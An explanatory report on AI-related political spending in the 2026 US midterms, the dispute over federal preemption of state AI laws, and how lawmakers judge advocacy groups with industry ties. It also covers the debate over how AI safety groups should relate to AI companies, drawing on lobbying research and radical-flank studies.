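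Leading the Future had a better start in March, when two candidates it supported won or led Republican primaries in Texas and a third advanced in North Carolina. Public First's early results were mixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). After the New York primary, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were almost certain to win. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

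The table shows the competitive races that were called by the morning after election day and in which White recorded more than $250,000 of AI money. A dash means White mentions no spending from that side in the account of the results.

| Race | Industry's side | Pro-regulation side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | – | Rogers lost |
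| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | – | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Evans lost to Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
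| Nebraska, Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group allied with Leading the Future, supplied the money in Michigan and Maine. Guardrails Alliance paid for the campaign against Buckhout, and You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, supported Rutinel. The other sums in the pro-regulation column came from Public First. The opposing groups spent at different stages in North Carolina, so the New York primary was the only large head-to-head contest.

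Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost in the closest races. Marques, whom Public First backed, did no better than Graham, whom Leading the Future backed. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but this is a generous reading because Republicans in general did badly.

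Data centres also gave voters a local reason to be angry with the industry. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline", and voters across the country rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. They may have been thinking of electricity bills and large buildings nearby, which are easier to see than the catastrophic risks on which most safety groups work.

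Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. That figure is hard to interpret without the same proportion for Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress were on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so a swing against the party would have unseated many of the industry's supporters even if AI had not influenced any votes.

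Groups that mainly opposed candidates rather than supporting them had the best record. All five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, as did all six opposed by a similar group, Tomorrow Together. Voters were turning against Republicans that year, so careful choice of targets could explain much of this. Guardrails Alliance had also annoyed possible allies by opposing some Democrats. Curi reported that other Democrats warned this could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

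The industry's supporters seemed disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, so it could still threaten individual candidates, though the results made that less frightening.

### The campaign against federal preemption

Both networks support some regulation. After Bores's defeat, Leading the Future said it wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The networks mainly disagree over whether such a framework should override state laws. Public First's side fears that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones.

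Anthropic's position leaves some room for compromise on federal preemption of state AI laws. When it announced its February gift, it said Public First Action "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". Amodei also wrote in 2025 that he preferred a single federal standard. A bill that combined preemption with strong safeguards might therefore divide the company from some of its allies.

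In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of such a bill, the nearly 300-page Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, it would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into national law, with better enforcement, and given more money to the federal centre that tests AI models. In return, it would have preempted many state laws on AI development.

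Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and some called it industry capture. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht complains that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

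Leicht liked the draft, and his description of the advertisements is a critic's. He also gives the case for opposing the draft. Public concern about AI was growing and states were still passing laws, so a later bill might offer more. The groups had also built a very broad alliance against an earlier attempt to block state laws. It included unions and child-safety campaigners, who had little reason to give up state protections in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

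The November elections made waiting look more sensible, since a Democratic Congress is likely to accept stricter terms than a Republican one. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also gained by refusing broad preemption in 2003. But waiting has a downside if AI improves faster than Congress acts, and any bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate. Leicht himself thought the Trahan–Obernolte draft would probably have failed anyway.

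His larger worry was that the advertisements may have made other legislators less willing to work with the safety groups. Members of Congress who care about AI safety but disagree with the groups about state laws have now seen one of those groups advertise against Trahan, a Democrat and possible partner who tried to write a compromise.

The episode is poor evidence that Anthropic had co-opted the groups. If ARI had been following the company's stated position, it would have had reason to bargain over the draft's safeguards instead of treating preemption as unacceptable. Anthropic might have disliked this draft for other reasons, so this is only suggestive. Leicht thought the pressure came from the groups' other allies, and joked that safety advocates risked acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Sympathetic allies can shift a group's demands as much as a company's grant can.

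### The attack on "independent" groups

On September 17 the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which described organisations that warn of AI's possible harms as backed by allies of Anthropic. A week later, Curi reported in Axios that allies of President Trump had opened a new front against the company and against safety advocates from effective altruism.

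"Backed by allies" can describe several kinds of ties. Anthropic gave money directly to Public First Action. Other groups have received grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has close ties to Anthropic's leaders and whose main funder was an early investor in the company. Still others may have a donor who merely agrees with Anthropic about regulation, and these groups may have no tie to the company itself.

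The foundation's ties are the hardest to judge. It was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so it did not adopt the cause to help the company. But because of its links to Anthropic, outsiders have reason to ask whether its grantees would criticise Anthropic as readily as they criticise OpenAI. A group can answer that more fully by publishing its donors and pointing to occasions when it has opposed Anthropic than by saying only that it took no money from the company.

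Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action made the accusation that AI safety groups were a front for the company more believable. Before 2026, critics had to rely on overlapping friendships and investments as evidence. Afterwards they could cite the $40 million in gifts, even when writing about a group that had received none of it. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud was similarly used as an argument against effective altruists who had never taken his money.

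Public First has tried to avoid being tied to one party. In July it announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The project may reassure Republicans who suspect the movement of working for Democrats, but it does less to reassure those who suspect it of working for Anthropic.

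### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. By the end of the day, investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Many of its employees and early investors, who now hold publicly traded shares, care deeply about AI safety.

Leicht had predicted in the summer that such listings would start a flood of political money within a year. If shareholders gave away 0.1% of the company's value, that would be $1.75 billion, about 22 times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 races. Employees usually can't sell their shares until some months after a listing, so donations are more likely to rise in 2027 and in the presidential primaries that follow.

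Leicht feared that the few groups ready to use the money would receive too much of it, making them easier for opponents to attack. Some early donors were already unhappy with the results in New York.

The listing will also make it harder to separate safety money from Anthropic's money. A former employee who sells all her shares and gives the proceeds to a safety group no longer gains if a law helps the company, though critics can still point out that her wealth came from Anthropic. A former employee who keeps most of her shares still has a stake in the company, and so does a group counting on her next gift, since its income may rise and fall with the share price. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing but were about 45% above it on December 4, according to Fortune.

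## How lawmakers and the public judge groups with industry ties

Micah Lasher promised to take no cues from either AI company, a blunt answer to a problem every legislator has. Few legislators can check a technical bill themselves, so they rely partly on who supports it. An endorsement helps them only if the endorser would probably not have supported a bad bill, and money from an interested company makes that less certain.

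### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a lawmaker gives a bill a 50% chance of serving the public, and that an independent group would endorse 80% of good bills and 20% of bad ones. Out of 50 good bills and 50 bad ones, the group would endorse 40 good ones and 10 bad ones. Since 40 of the 50 endorsed bills are good, the group's endorsement raises the lawmaker's estimate to 80%.

Now suppose the group's funder would profit from the bill, and the group would endorse 90% of good bills and 60% of bad ones. It would then endorse 45 good bills and 30 bad ones, so its endorsement raises the estimate only to 60%. A company that would lose money under the bill might endorse only 30% of good bills and 5% of bad ones, so its endorsement would raise the estimate to about 86%.

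| Endorser | Endorses good bills | Endorses bad bills | Estimate if it endorses | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Group whose funder would profit | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Company that would lose money | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

The last column shows that a lawmaker learns as much from the funded group's refusal to endorse the bill as from an independent group's refusal. A group with industry money is therefore most persuasive when it takes a position its funder dislikes, though it can lose funding by doing so. Bertrand and colleagues describe how Peabody Coal explained, "We only give money to our friends," after it stopped giving to the NAACP's St. Louis branch, which had criticised fossil fuels in comments to the EPA.

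Endorsements from three independent groups raise the lawmaker's estimate above 98%. If the three groups share a funder, the second and third endorsements may add nothing to the first. A funded group would endorse 90% of good bills and 60% of bad ones if the funder got its endorsement regardless of merit half the time and the group judged for itself, like the independent group, the other half. If the funder's pressure falls on all three groups at once, they would all endorse about 76% of good bills and 50% of bad ones, and the estimate stays at 60%. With ten such groups it falls to 53%, because unanimous support from so many grantees mostly shows that the funder wanted the bill.

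This assumes that the lawmaker knows who funds each group. If the tie is secret, she puts the bill's chances at 80% when she should put them at 60%. If she suspects that a quarter of seemingly independent groups have an industry funder but cannot tell which, any one group's endorsement raises her estimate only to 73%, so groups that never took industry money lose influence because others hid theirs.

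### Endorsement against interest

A company's support for a bill is strong evidence that the bill is good only if the bill would leave the company worse off. The company may expect to profit because the bill would cost its rivals more, as bootleggers profit from bans on Sunday liquor sales in Bruce Yandle's example. It may also expect regulation sooner or later and back the mildest version it can get, as Philip Morris did in 2001. If a company would endorse 20% of good bills but 40% of weak ones, its endorsement should lower a lawmaker's estimate of the chance that a bill is good from 50% to 33%.

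Philip Morris International's position on smoking bans shows how hard these cases are to tell apart. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* (Weishaar, Amos and Collin, 2015) examines the lobbying over a European Union recommendation on smoke-free places, which governments negotiated between 2007 and 2009. Most cigarette makers asked for exemptions, such as designated smoking rooms. Philip Morris International supported a total smoking ban in shops, banks, hospitals and other indoor public spaces. In the same submission, it promoted smokeless tobacco and asked that people be free to use it where smoking was banned, so it was accepting restrictions on cigarettes while seeking an advantage for another of its products.

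The public may not look that closely, since Philip Morris's ratings in its own poll improved once people knew it supported FDA regulation. But people in its focus groups trusted business reasons more than moral ones, so a company that admits what it hopes to gain may be a more convincing ally than one that claims to act on principle.

### Congressional staff and mixed coalitions

Staff decide much of what reaches a member of Congress. In *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress*, LaPira (2013) recruited Washington-based congressional staff for an experiment that simulated lobbying on health policy. The experiment varied whether a credible coalition was promoting an issue and whether it argued from values or from evidence. Staff gave priority to the issues that credible coalitions promoted. Evidence also helped, but only among staff who ruled out options that failed a key test instead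 of weighing strengths against weaknesses.

This is good evidence that who delivers a message matters in Congress. But a coalition can lack credibility for many reasons besides industry money, and choosing which issue to look at first is very different from voting.

Lorenz's study tracked what committees did with more than 4,700 bills in Congress. The link between diverse support and a committee's attention was stronger for bills from the majority party and at times when neither party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Committee leaders then have most reason to ask whether a bill can pass, and they may value a mixed coalition, such as the US Climate Action Partnership, as a sign that it can. In the worked example, the lawmaker wanted to know whether the bill was good. When the question is instead whether a bill can pass, a controversial company can help it through committee even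 if nobody there trusts the company.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that combined different interests were more likely than coalitions of similar groups to get the policy they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less likely on issues that attracted few.

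Junk's explanation is that policymakers fear the political consequences of acting on a prominent issue without broad support, and that outside pressure gives unlikely partners more reason to cooperate. That added cooperation could make a coalition more successful without changing any politician's opinion of it. Junk measured whether coalitions got their way, not what policymakers thought, so the results cannot separate the two effects. If the pattern also holds for AI, a joint campaign by safety groups and companies would be more useful now, after an expensive election fight, than when few lobbyists cared about the subject.

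The balance within a coalition may also matter. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 rules that US agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with varied kinds of organisation, but not from those dominated by business interests. A movement that keeps recruiting companies could eventually lose the advantage it sought.

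Lorenz, Junk and Dwidar all studied coalitions that had chosen their own causes. Groups and companies may work together mainly on measures that are already likely to succeed, which would make mixed coalitions look more influential than they are.

### Politicians and boycotted companies

Politicians have their own reputations to protect, and they may distance themselves from a company in trouble by returning its campaign contributions. In *Blacklisted Benefactors*, McDonnell and Werner (2015) searched six large US newspapers for boycotts between 1990 and 2007 and matched 203 cases of a boycotted company with 203 similar companies not facing one. They then compared contributions from the companies' political committees in the quarters before and after each boycott. The share that politicians returned rose by 1.6 percentage points relative to the matched companies, roughly doubling.

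Even after the share of money refused doubled to about 3%, politicians kept about 97%. Some boycotted companies may have avoided refusals by giving less. Representative Charlie Gonzalez of Texas recommended this after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, saying it made sense for a company to "suspend campaign money during a period of scrutiny". The explosion also cost environmental groups with oil-industry ties some of their donations.

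Politicians reacted mainly to boycotts that got attention. When more than one newspaper article covered a boycott, the increase in refunds was about twice the average, but when only one did, refunds did not rise significantly. Nor did they rise significantly for companies that publicised their good works after the boycott, whereas giving in to the boycotters brought no clear benefit. A company can publicise a partnership with a respected charity in the same way, so a movement group may be helping a boycotted company keep its support in Congress. These comparisons rely on smaller samples and are less certain than the overall result.

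McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that the published version of the research also found that boycotted companies appeared at fewer congressional hearings and lost government contracts worth roughly $167 million in a quarter. Most of the returned contributions had gone to Democrats. McDonnell's explanation was that people already expect conservatives to be close to business, so Republicans have less to lose from the association.

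Werner told Brooks in *Q&A* that boycotted companies stayed active in politics but turned to methods that are harder to trace, such as lobbying. Their chief executives also gave more of their own money, while the company committees gave less. Politicians seem to have objected more to a visible link to the companies than to their influence.

If politicians treat non-profits the same way, a group whose funder is caught in a scandal would lose joint press conferences before private meetings. But McDonnell and Werner measured how politicians dealt with companies, not with the groups those companies fund, so this is only a plausible extension.

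### Regulators and hidden grants

Officials can hold a tie against a group only if they know about it. Bertrand and colleagues traced company grants to non-profits that commented on federal rules, and found signs that officials often do not know about such ties. Among companies that commented on the same rule, the agency's final discussion was closer to the comments of companies whose recent grantees had also commented, though only by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited these companies 33% more often. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency hardly changed these results.

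An official who knew about the grant should have given the second comment little extra weight, as in the worked example. Agencies paid more attention instead, which suggests that they thought the grantee was independent of the company. Marquis, commenting on the research in Stanford Social Innovation Review, also thought that regulators "likely think the nonprofits are independent". But nobody asked the regulators what they thought. A company might also fund a non-profit when it has an unusually strong case, and the agency might be responding to the strength of that case.

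Such ties are common. All the non-profits in the study had received a grant from a large company's foundation at some time. About a quarter of their comments were on rules that one of their donors had also commented on, before or after making a grant.

Officials have sometimes cited industry-funded groups by name in their decisions. The NAACP's Florida conference received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it sent the state's Public Service Commission comments taken word for word from the company's lobbying material. The commission cited those comments in a decision that cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90%. The judge who struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks cited briefs from two non-profits that had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

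But a citation does not prove influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments they reject so that they can defend the rule in court. Some of the extra citations that Bertrand and colleagues found may therefore have been a legal precaution.

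Grantees' comments had less effect at agencies led by a Republican president's appointees. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that these officials may care less about support from outside the business world. Together with the Democratic refunds, this hints that a company's associations matter more to Democrats, whether those associations help or embarrass the company.

Controversy can also make officials rely more on endorsements. McDonnell and Werner cite Hiatt and Park's 2013 study of applications to approve genetically modified plants. Protests made approval less likely, but they also led regulators to rely more on the support of powerful industry organisations.

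### Evidence in comments on AI

A group can depend less on its reputation by giving officials evidence they can check. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. They also examined 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, which mostly cited websites, and universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses.

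These results count against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments. Companies can also reach officials through channels such as lobbying and congressional hearings, where they may have less need to cite sources.

Tran and colleagues call the civil-society groups "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of choices open to policymakers. A count of citations is not enough to support that claim, because a group can choose its references to favour one policy, and the researchers did not record what each comment recommended. Some commenters also relied heavily on their own work. Thirty-eight of them, including 13 civil-society groups and 10 businesses, made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own organisation.

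The study also sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funding, so an AI safety group with money from Anthropic would count as civil society just like one without it. Many of the 40 proceedings had not produced a regulation, so the researchers could not test whether the evidence had changed any official's mind.

### Companies that avoided the tobacco industry

Companies also worry that officials will judge them by their allies. In the European debate over smoke-free places, Weishaar and colleagues interviewed 35 people and looked for links among the 176 organisations that had answered an official consultation. Several business associations opposed a comprehensive policy and had met tobacco companies to exchange information, but didn't want to side with the companies in public. The researchers found only one link between a tobacco-related organisation and one outside the industry,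 the German Employers' Confederation, and attributed the lack of others to "fear of association".

Some ventilation companies refused any contact with cigarette makers, although both wanted to keep smoking rooms legal. Health groups were still reluctant to work with these companies because many people already saw ventilation companies as allies of the tobacco industry.

With few outside allies, the cigarette makers tried to make their opposition look broader. Their European association urged national associations to submit identical responses, hoping for what one tobacco wholesaler called a "multiplier effect". Plagiarism-detection software showed that several submissions were 96% to 100% identical. The European Commission had classed 35 respondents as tobacco-related, so its officials had a good chance of recognising that many of the letters represented the same interest.

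The alliance stayed small because businesses feared association, but also because the recommendation was not binding, so they had little to gain from fighting it. When the EU later revised its binding law on tobacco products, the industry sent more than 2,300 submissions. The interviews are better evidence of what businesses feared than of how officials would have judged them, because only five of the 35 interviewees were politicians or civil servants. All were recalling events from several years earlier.

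### What the public does with a mixed partnership

Besley and colleagues' experiments with imaginary research partnerships suggest that the less trusted partner has more influence on public opinion. Working with Kellogg's lowered the Union of Concerned Scientists' score for fairness far more than it raised the company's. But participants knew who the partners were, whereas a regulator may have to search tax records to discover a grant. Participants were also judging whether research would be fair, not whether a bill could pass. A legislator who distrusts a company can still use its support to win votes for a bill. Members of the public don't have to win votes, so they have less reason to overlook the company's reputation.

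## The debate over how AI safety groups should deal with AI companies

For most of its history, the AI safety movement tried to influence AI companies by working closely with them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how supporters took jobs at frontier AI companies, in government and at think tanks. This approach helped to produce President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruited staff from leading companies to test those companies' models. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the industry began spending heavily on politics. Advocates now disagree about whether working closely with the companies still does more good than harm.

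### Treating every company as an opponent

PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, began his career in environmental policy. He told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative. He said that Exxon lied about the effects of fossil fuels, yet some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race.

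Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, goes further in *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"). She thinks Anthropic's responsible image is itself harmful, because it makes people who might have opposed the whole industry hesitate, and because the company's claim that it can build superintelligence safely makes the attempt seem acceptable. If campaigners brought down Anthropic's rivals but spared Anthropic, she argues, they would have won the race for it. She also accuses the company of twice dropping voluntary safety commitments that it wanted to break, and of privately lobbying against regulation.

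Outsiders can't easily check the charge about private lobbying, but Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that many AI companies supported regulation less in private than in public. Anthropic's public record is evidence against the charge, since the company endorsed SB 53 and has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for stronger oversight.

Refusing to distinguish between companies also has a practical drawback, because a company that campaigners will condemn whatever it does has less reason to accept a rule that its rivals are fighting. The McToxics campaign, by contrast, stopped once McDonald's gave up its foam boxes, so the company gained something by giving way. Elmore can offer companies less in return for concessions. She thinks nobody should build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and the consent of the public, so for now a company could satisfy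 her only by stopping.

### Working with the more cautious companies

People who favour cooperation think that if someone is going to build very powerful AI, it should be someone who worries about its risks. Elmore, who rejects this argument, describes two parts of it: that researchers can learn to make AI safe only by building it, and that a careful company crowds out careless ones.

Many people in the movement acted on this view. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, prominent figures encouraged engineers to apply and wealthy allies invested, according to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation rooted in effective altruism, kept recommending jobs there. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, although he believed companies like it were building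 something with a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. *The moral critic of the AI industry* calls his long explanation anguished, and Elmore's public comment on the move was "Sellout".

Anthropic gave its supporters some encouragement in 2026 when it said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. Elmore says she had heard that the company could not agree even to a conditional pause because that would be anti-competitive. The statement commits Anthropic to nothing, but campaigners can show it to lawmakers.

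A company can also change after a movement has helped to build it. *Anthropic's leading researchers* argues that Anthropic already has, moving from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling models for use by Amazon and the military. Early supporters have little influence over a company that has since found much richer investors. In a survey quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, compared the situation to people "super concerned about climate change" having founded the three biggest oil companies.

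Anthropic's political fights may also make its expertise less useful to an ally, because a safety group that uses that expertise to brief a lawmaker is relying on a party to the dispute. Anton Leicht argued in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, in December 2025 that the company could be a neutral authority, a policy advocate or a political renegade, but no longer all three.

### Backing the same bill without a tie

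A group can support a bill that a company also supports without taking the company's money or agreeing on a message, and it can oppose the same company on the next bill. This leaves it free to ask for more, a freedom that the environmental members of USCAP partly gave up.

Encode, which like Anthropic backed SB 53, builds its alliances around particular measures. It began as a network of unpaid students and struggled to turn their energy into results, according to *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass…*, which features Encode's founder. It then began uniting people who already had a stake in AI policy. Its allies against federal preemption included AI safety researchers, conservatives who campaign on family issues, performers who feared that AI would imitate their voices, and mothers who blamed AI companion apps for their children's deaths. Encode considers such unlikely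 coalitions its strategic advantage. Industry groups on the other side of the preemption debate fought among themselves.

Opponents may not distinguish between supporting a company's bill and supporting the company. In 2025, White House advisers attacked both Anthropic and safety groups that had never taken its money. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht also warns against "politically poisoned wins". If safety groups join environmentalists against data centres, for example, or help to pass a broad state bill, then in the next political fight opponents will blame them for every unpopular clause.

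### Dividing the work

PauseAI, an international organisation separate from PauseAI US, wants different groups to do different jobs. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes draw on the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought that lasting movements need four roles and tend to stall when one is missing.

| Role | Task | Examples in AI safety, according to PauseAI |
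|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understand the problem and make concern about it normal | Science communicators, and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton |
| Change agent | Organise concerned people into a lasting constituency | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Brief politicians and draft policy | The policy groups ControlAI and MIRI |
| Rebel | Force the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups that build on general hostility to AI |

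PauseAI says its protests are meant to show politicians how many voters care. At its Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI takes a milder view of company leaders than Elmore does. Da Rui and Fournes think some leaders are reckless and need binding rules, but that others stay in the race because they think it is inevitable and might accept a pause if their peers did.

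This arrangement needs some agreement about the goal. Cathy Rogers, a consultant at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement's many tactics work together because everyone wants less warming. She was unsure whether AI's critics could agree on a single aim. A group bargaining for disclosure rules may see a new law as progress, while a group that wants a treaty to stop AI development may think the same law makes the race to build it look respectable.

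Audiences may also fail to tell campaign groups apart, so one group's reputation can affect another's even when no company is involved. A commenter on PauseAI's LessWrong forum post, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, said that PauseAI and PauseAI US would share a reputation, whatever their legal status, unless one changed its name. Another refused to fund PauseAI while it shared a name with Elmore's organisation, complaining of her personal attacks on people in the field.

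### The radical flank effect

Radicals can make moderates look reasonable by contrast (the positive radical flank effect), but their bad reputation can also spread to moderates (the negative radical flank effect).

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on whether a radical group raises or lowers support for a moderate group in the same movement. In the climate experiment, participants read about a group called Climate Action Today. It demanded either a phase-out of fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or an end to all fossil fuel use within one year. Some participants read that the group held peaceful marches, while others read that its activists had damaged fossil fuel companies' property and thrown stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then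 read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 when the first group had marched and 73.2 when it had used violence. The other experiment, on animal rights groups, also found a small gain for the moderates. In both experiments, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them.

The radical group's demands made no significant difference to support for the moderate group. PauseAI makes a radical demand but doesn't allow its members to break the law. If the result carries over to AI safety, lawful protests for a pause will do little to improve the public's view of moderate groups. Legislators and companies might react differently, since they have to bargain over the demands.

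Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that reading about the two groups in quick succession encourages participants to contrast them. Surveys around real protests are less artificial. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose, though there were also some signs of polarisation.

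The gain may be brief and may depend on the audience. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When Last Generation, a group known for road blockades, had received heavy coverage in the previous 30 days, articles were more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future. Comments on left-leaning news sites were also more favourable, but comments on right-leaning sites were less favourable. The benefits did not last.

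Moderate groups can benefit from distancing themselves from radicals. *They're going too far* reports an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults in which a moderate climate group gained from the presence of radicals only if it distanced itself from their actions instead of endorsing them.

A disruptive group can help its cause even when people dislike it. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that Just Stop Oil got much more press attention than Greenpeace and pushed politicians to address new oil and gas licences. It did not turn the public against cutting emissions, though its effect on support for climate activism was less clear.

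The effect is most likely to turn negative when opponents persuade people that radicals and moderates are one group, and violence makes this easier. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack, but journalists still reported the connection.

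### Leicht's criticisms

Leicht doubts that AI safety groups can keep enough distance from a radical wing, partly because the same donors are likely to fund both. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he argues that a visibly funded mass movement would look manufactured. He thinks the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 because lawmakers believed the opposition was genuine. If safety donors had already been funding a movement, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the calls to Congress as the work of organised interests. He argues that politicians care about 5,000 activists as a sign of what many more people think, rather than for the activists' own votes. Paid organising makes that sign less convincing, even when some of the callers would have called anyway.

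He also thinks safety experts no longer appear neutral. In 2023, politicians knew they understood little about AI and welcomed briefings, which experts could also use to warn them about its risks. Many politicians now have their own opinions, and an aide can find out with one search which side an expert took on SB 1047. Refusing company money would not solve this problem, because the expert's own record makes them look partisan.

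Leicht's third complaint is about safety groups' allies. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he points out that nearly everyone worried about AI united against preemption because nobody wanted to lose state laws for nothing. But he thinks this alliance now makes it hard for safety groups to accept preemption in return for rules on frontier AI, which helps to explain why they rejected the Trahan–Obernolte draft.

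Leicht expects a campaign for a pause to have the same trouble. In late March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a coalition worried about jobs, inequality and the environment would settle for a ban in the United States alone, and that AI development would then move abroad. He does not expect a radical flank effect to make a milder version more acceptable. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the proposal within hours as "idiocy" and "China First", and did not offer a milder version.

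Leicht prefers narrow organisations that speak for a real constituency, and he names Encode as a good example. In 2026 he added that money from newly rich AI company employees should flow through many separate channels, since a left-wing populist may refuse to meet any group with ties to an AI company, and a conservative may avoid donors with Democratic roots. But if the donors all made their money from Anthropic shares, the channels might not look very separate to a lawmaker. She would have some reason to discount agreement among the groups, just as she would if they shared a funder.

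### Replies from those who want a movement

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply published on LessWrong, argues that a movement against AI is coming anyway, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. Its writer also thinks that calling for an international pause makes people more aware of AI's dangers in general, which could help very different measures. In the comments, Leicht agreed that the movement would come but disagreed that safety advocates should attach their cause to it. He wrote that advocates could be strong enough to damage their own position but too weak to control a much larger movement. The writer found that combination unlikely, because advocates with little influence over a movement's demands would probably not have made a pause popular.

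Alex McCoy of the political advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI, that organised constituencies will shape what it does, and that safety advocates who stay out of politics will see their concerns left out. In a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so an alliance with people worried about jobs or children may be the only way to get it onto the agenda. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI risk to the public, calls such issues "side roads" to the same destination and says that people in AI safety who refuse to take them are stuck.

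Leicht conceded to Transformer that there is a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution. Rogers thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to follow complicated subjects.

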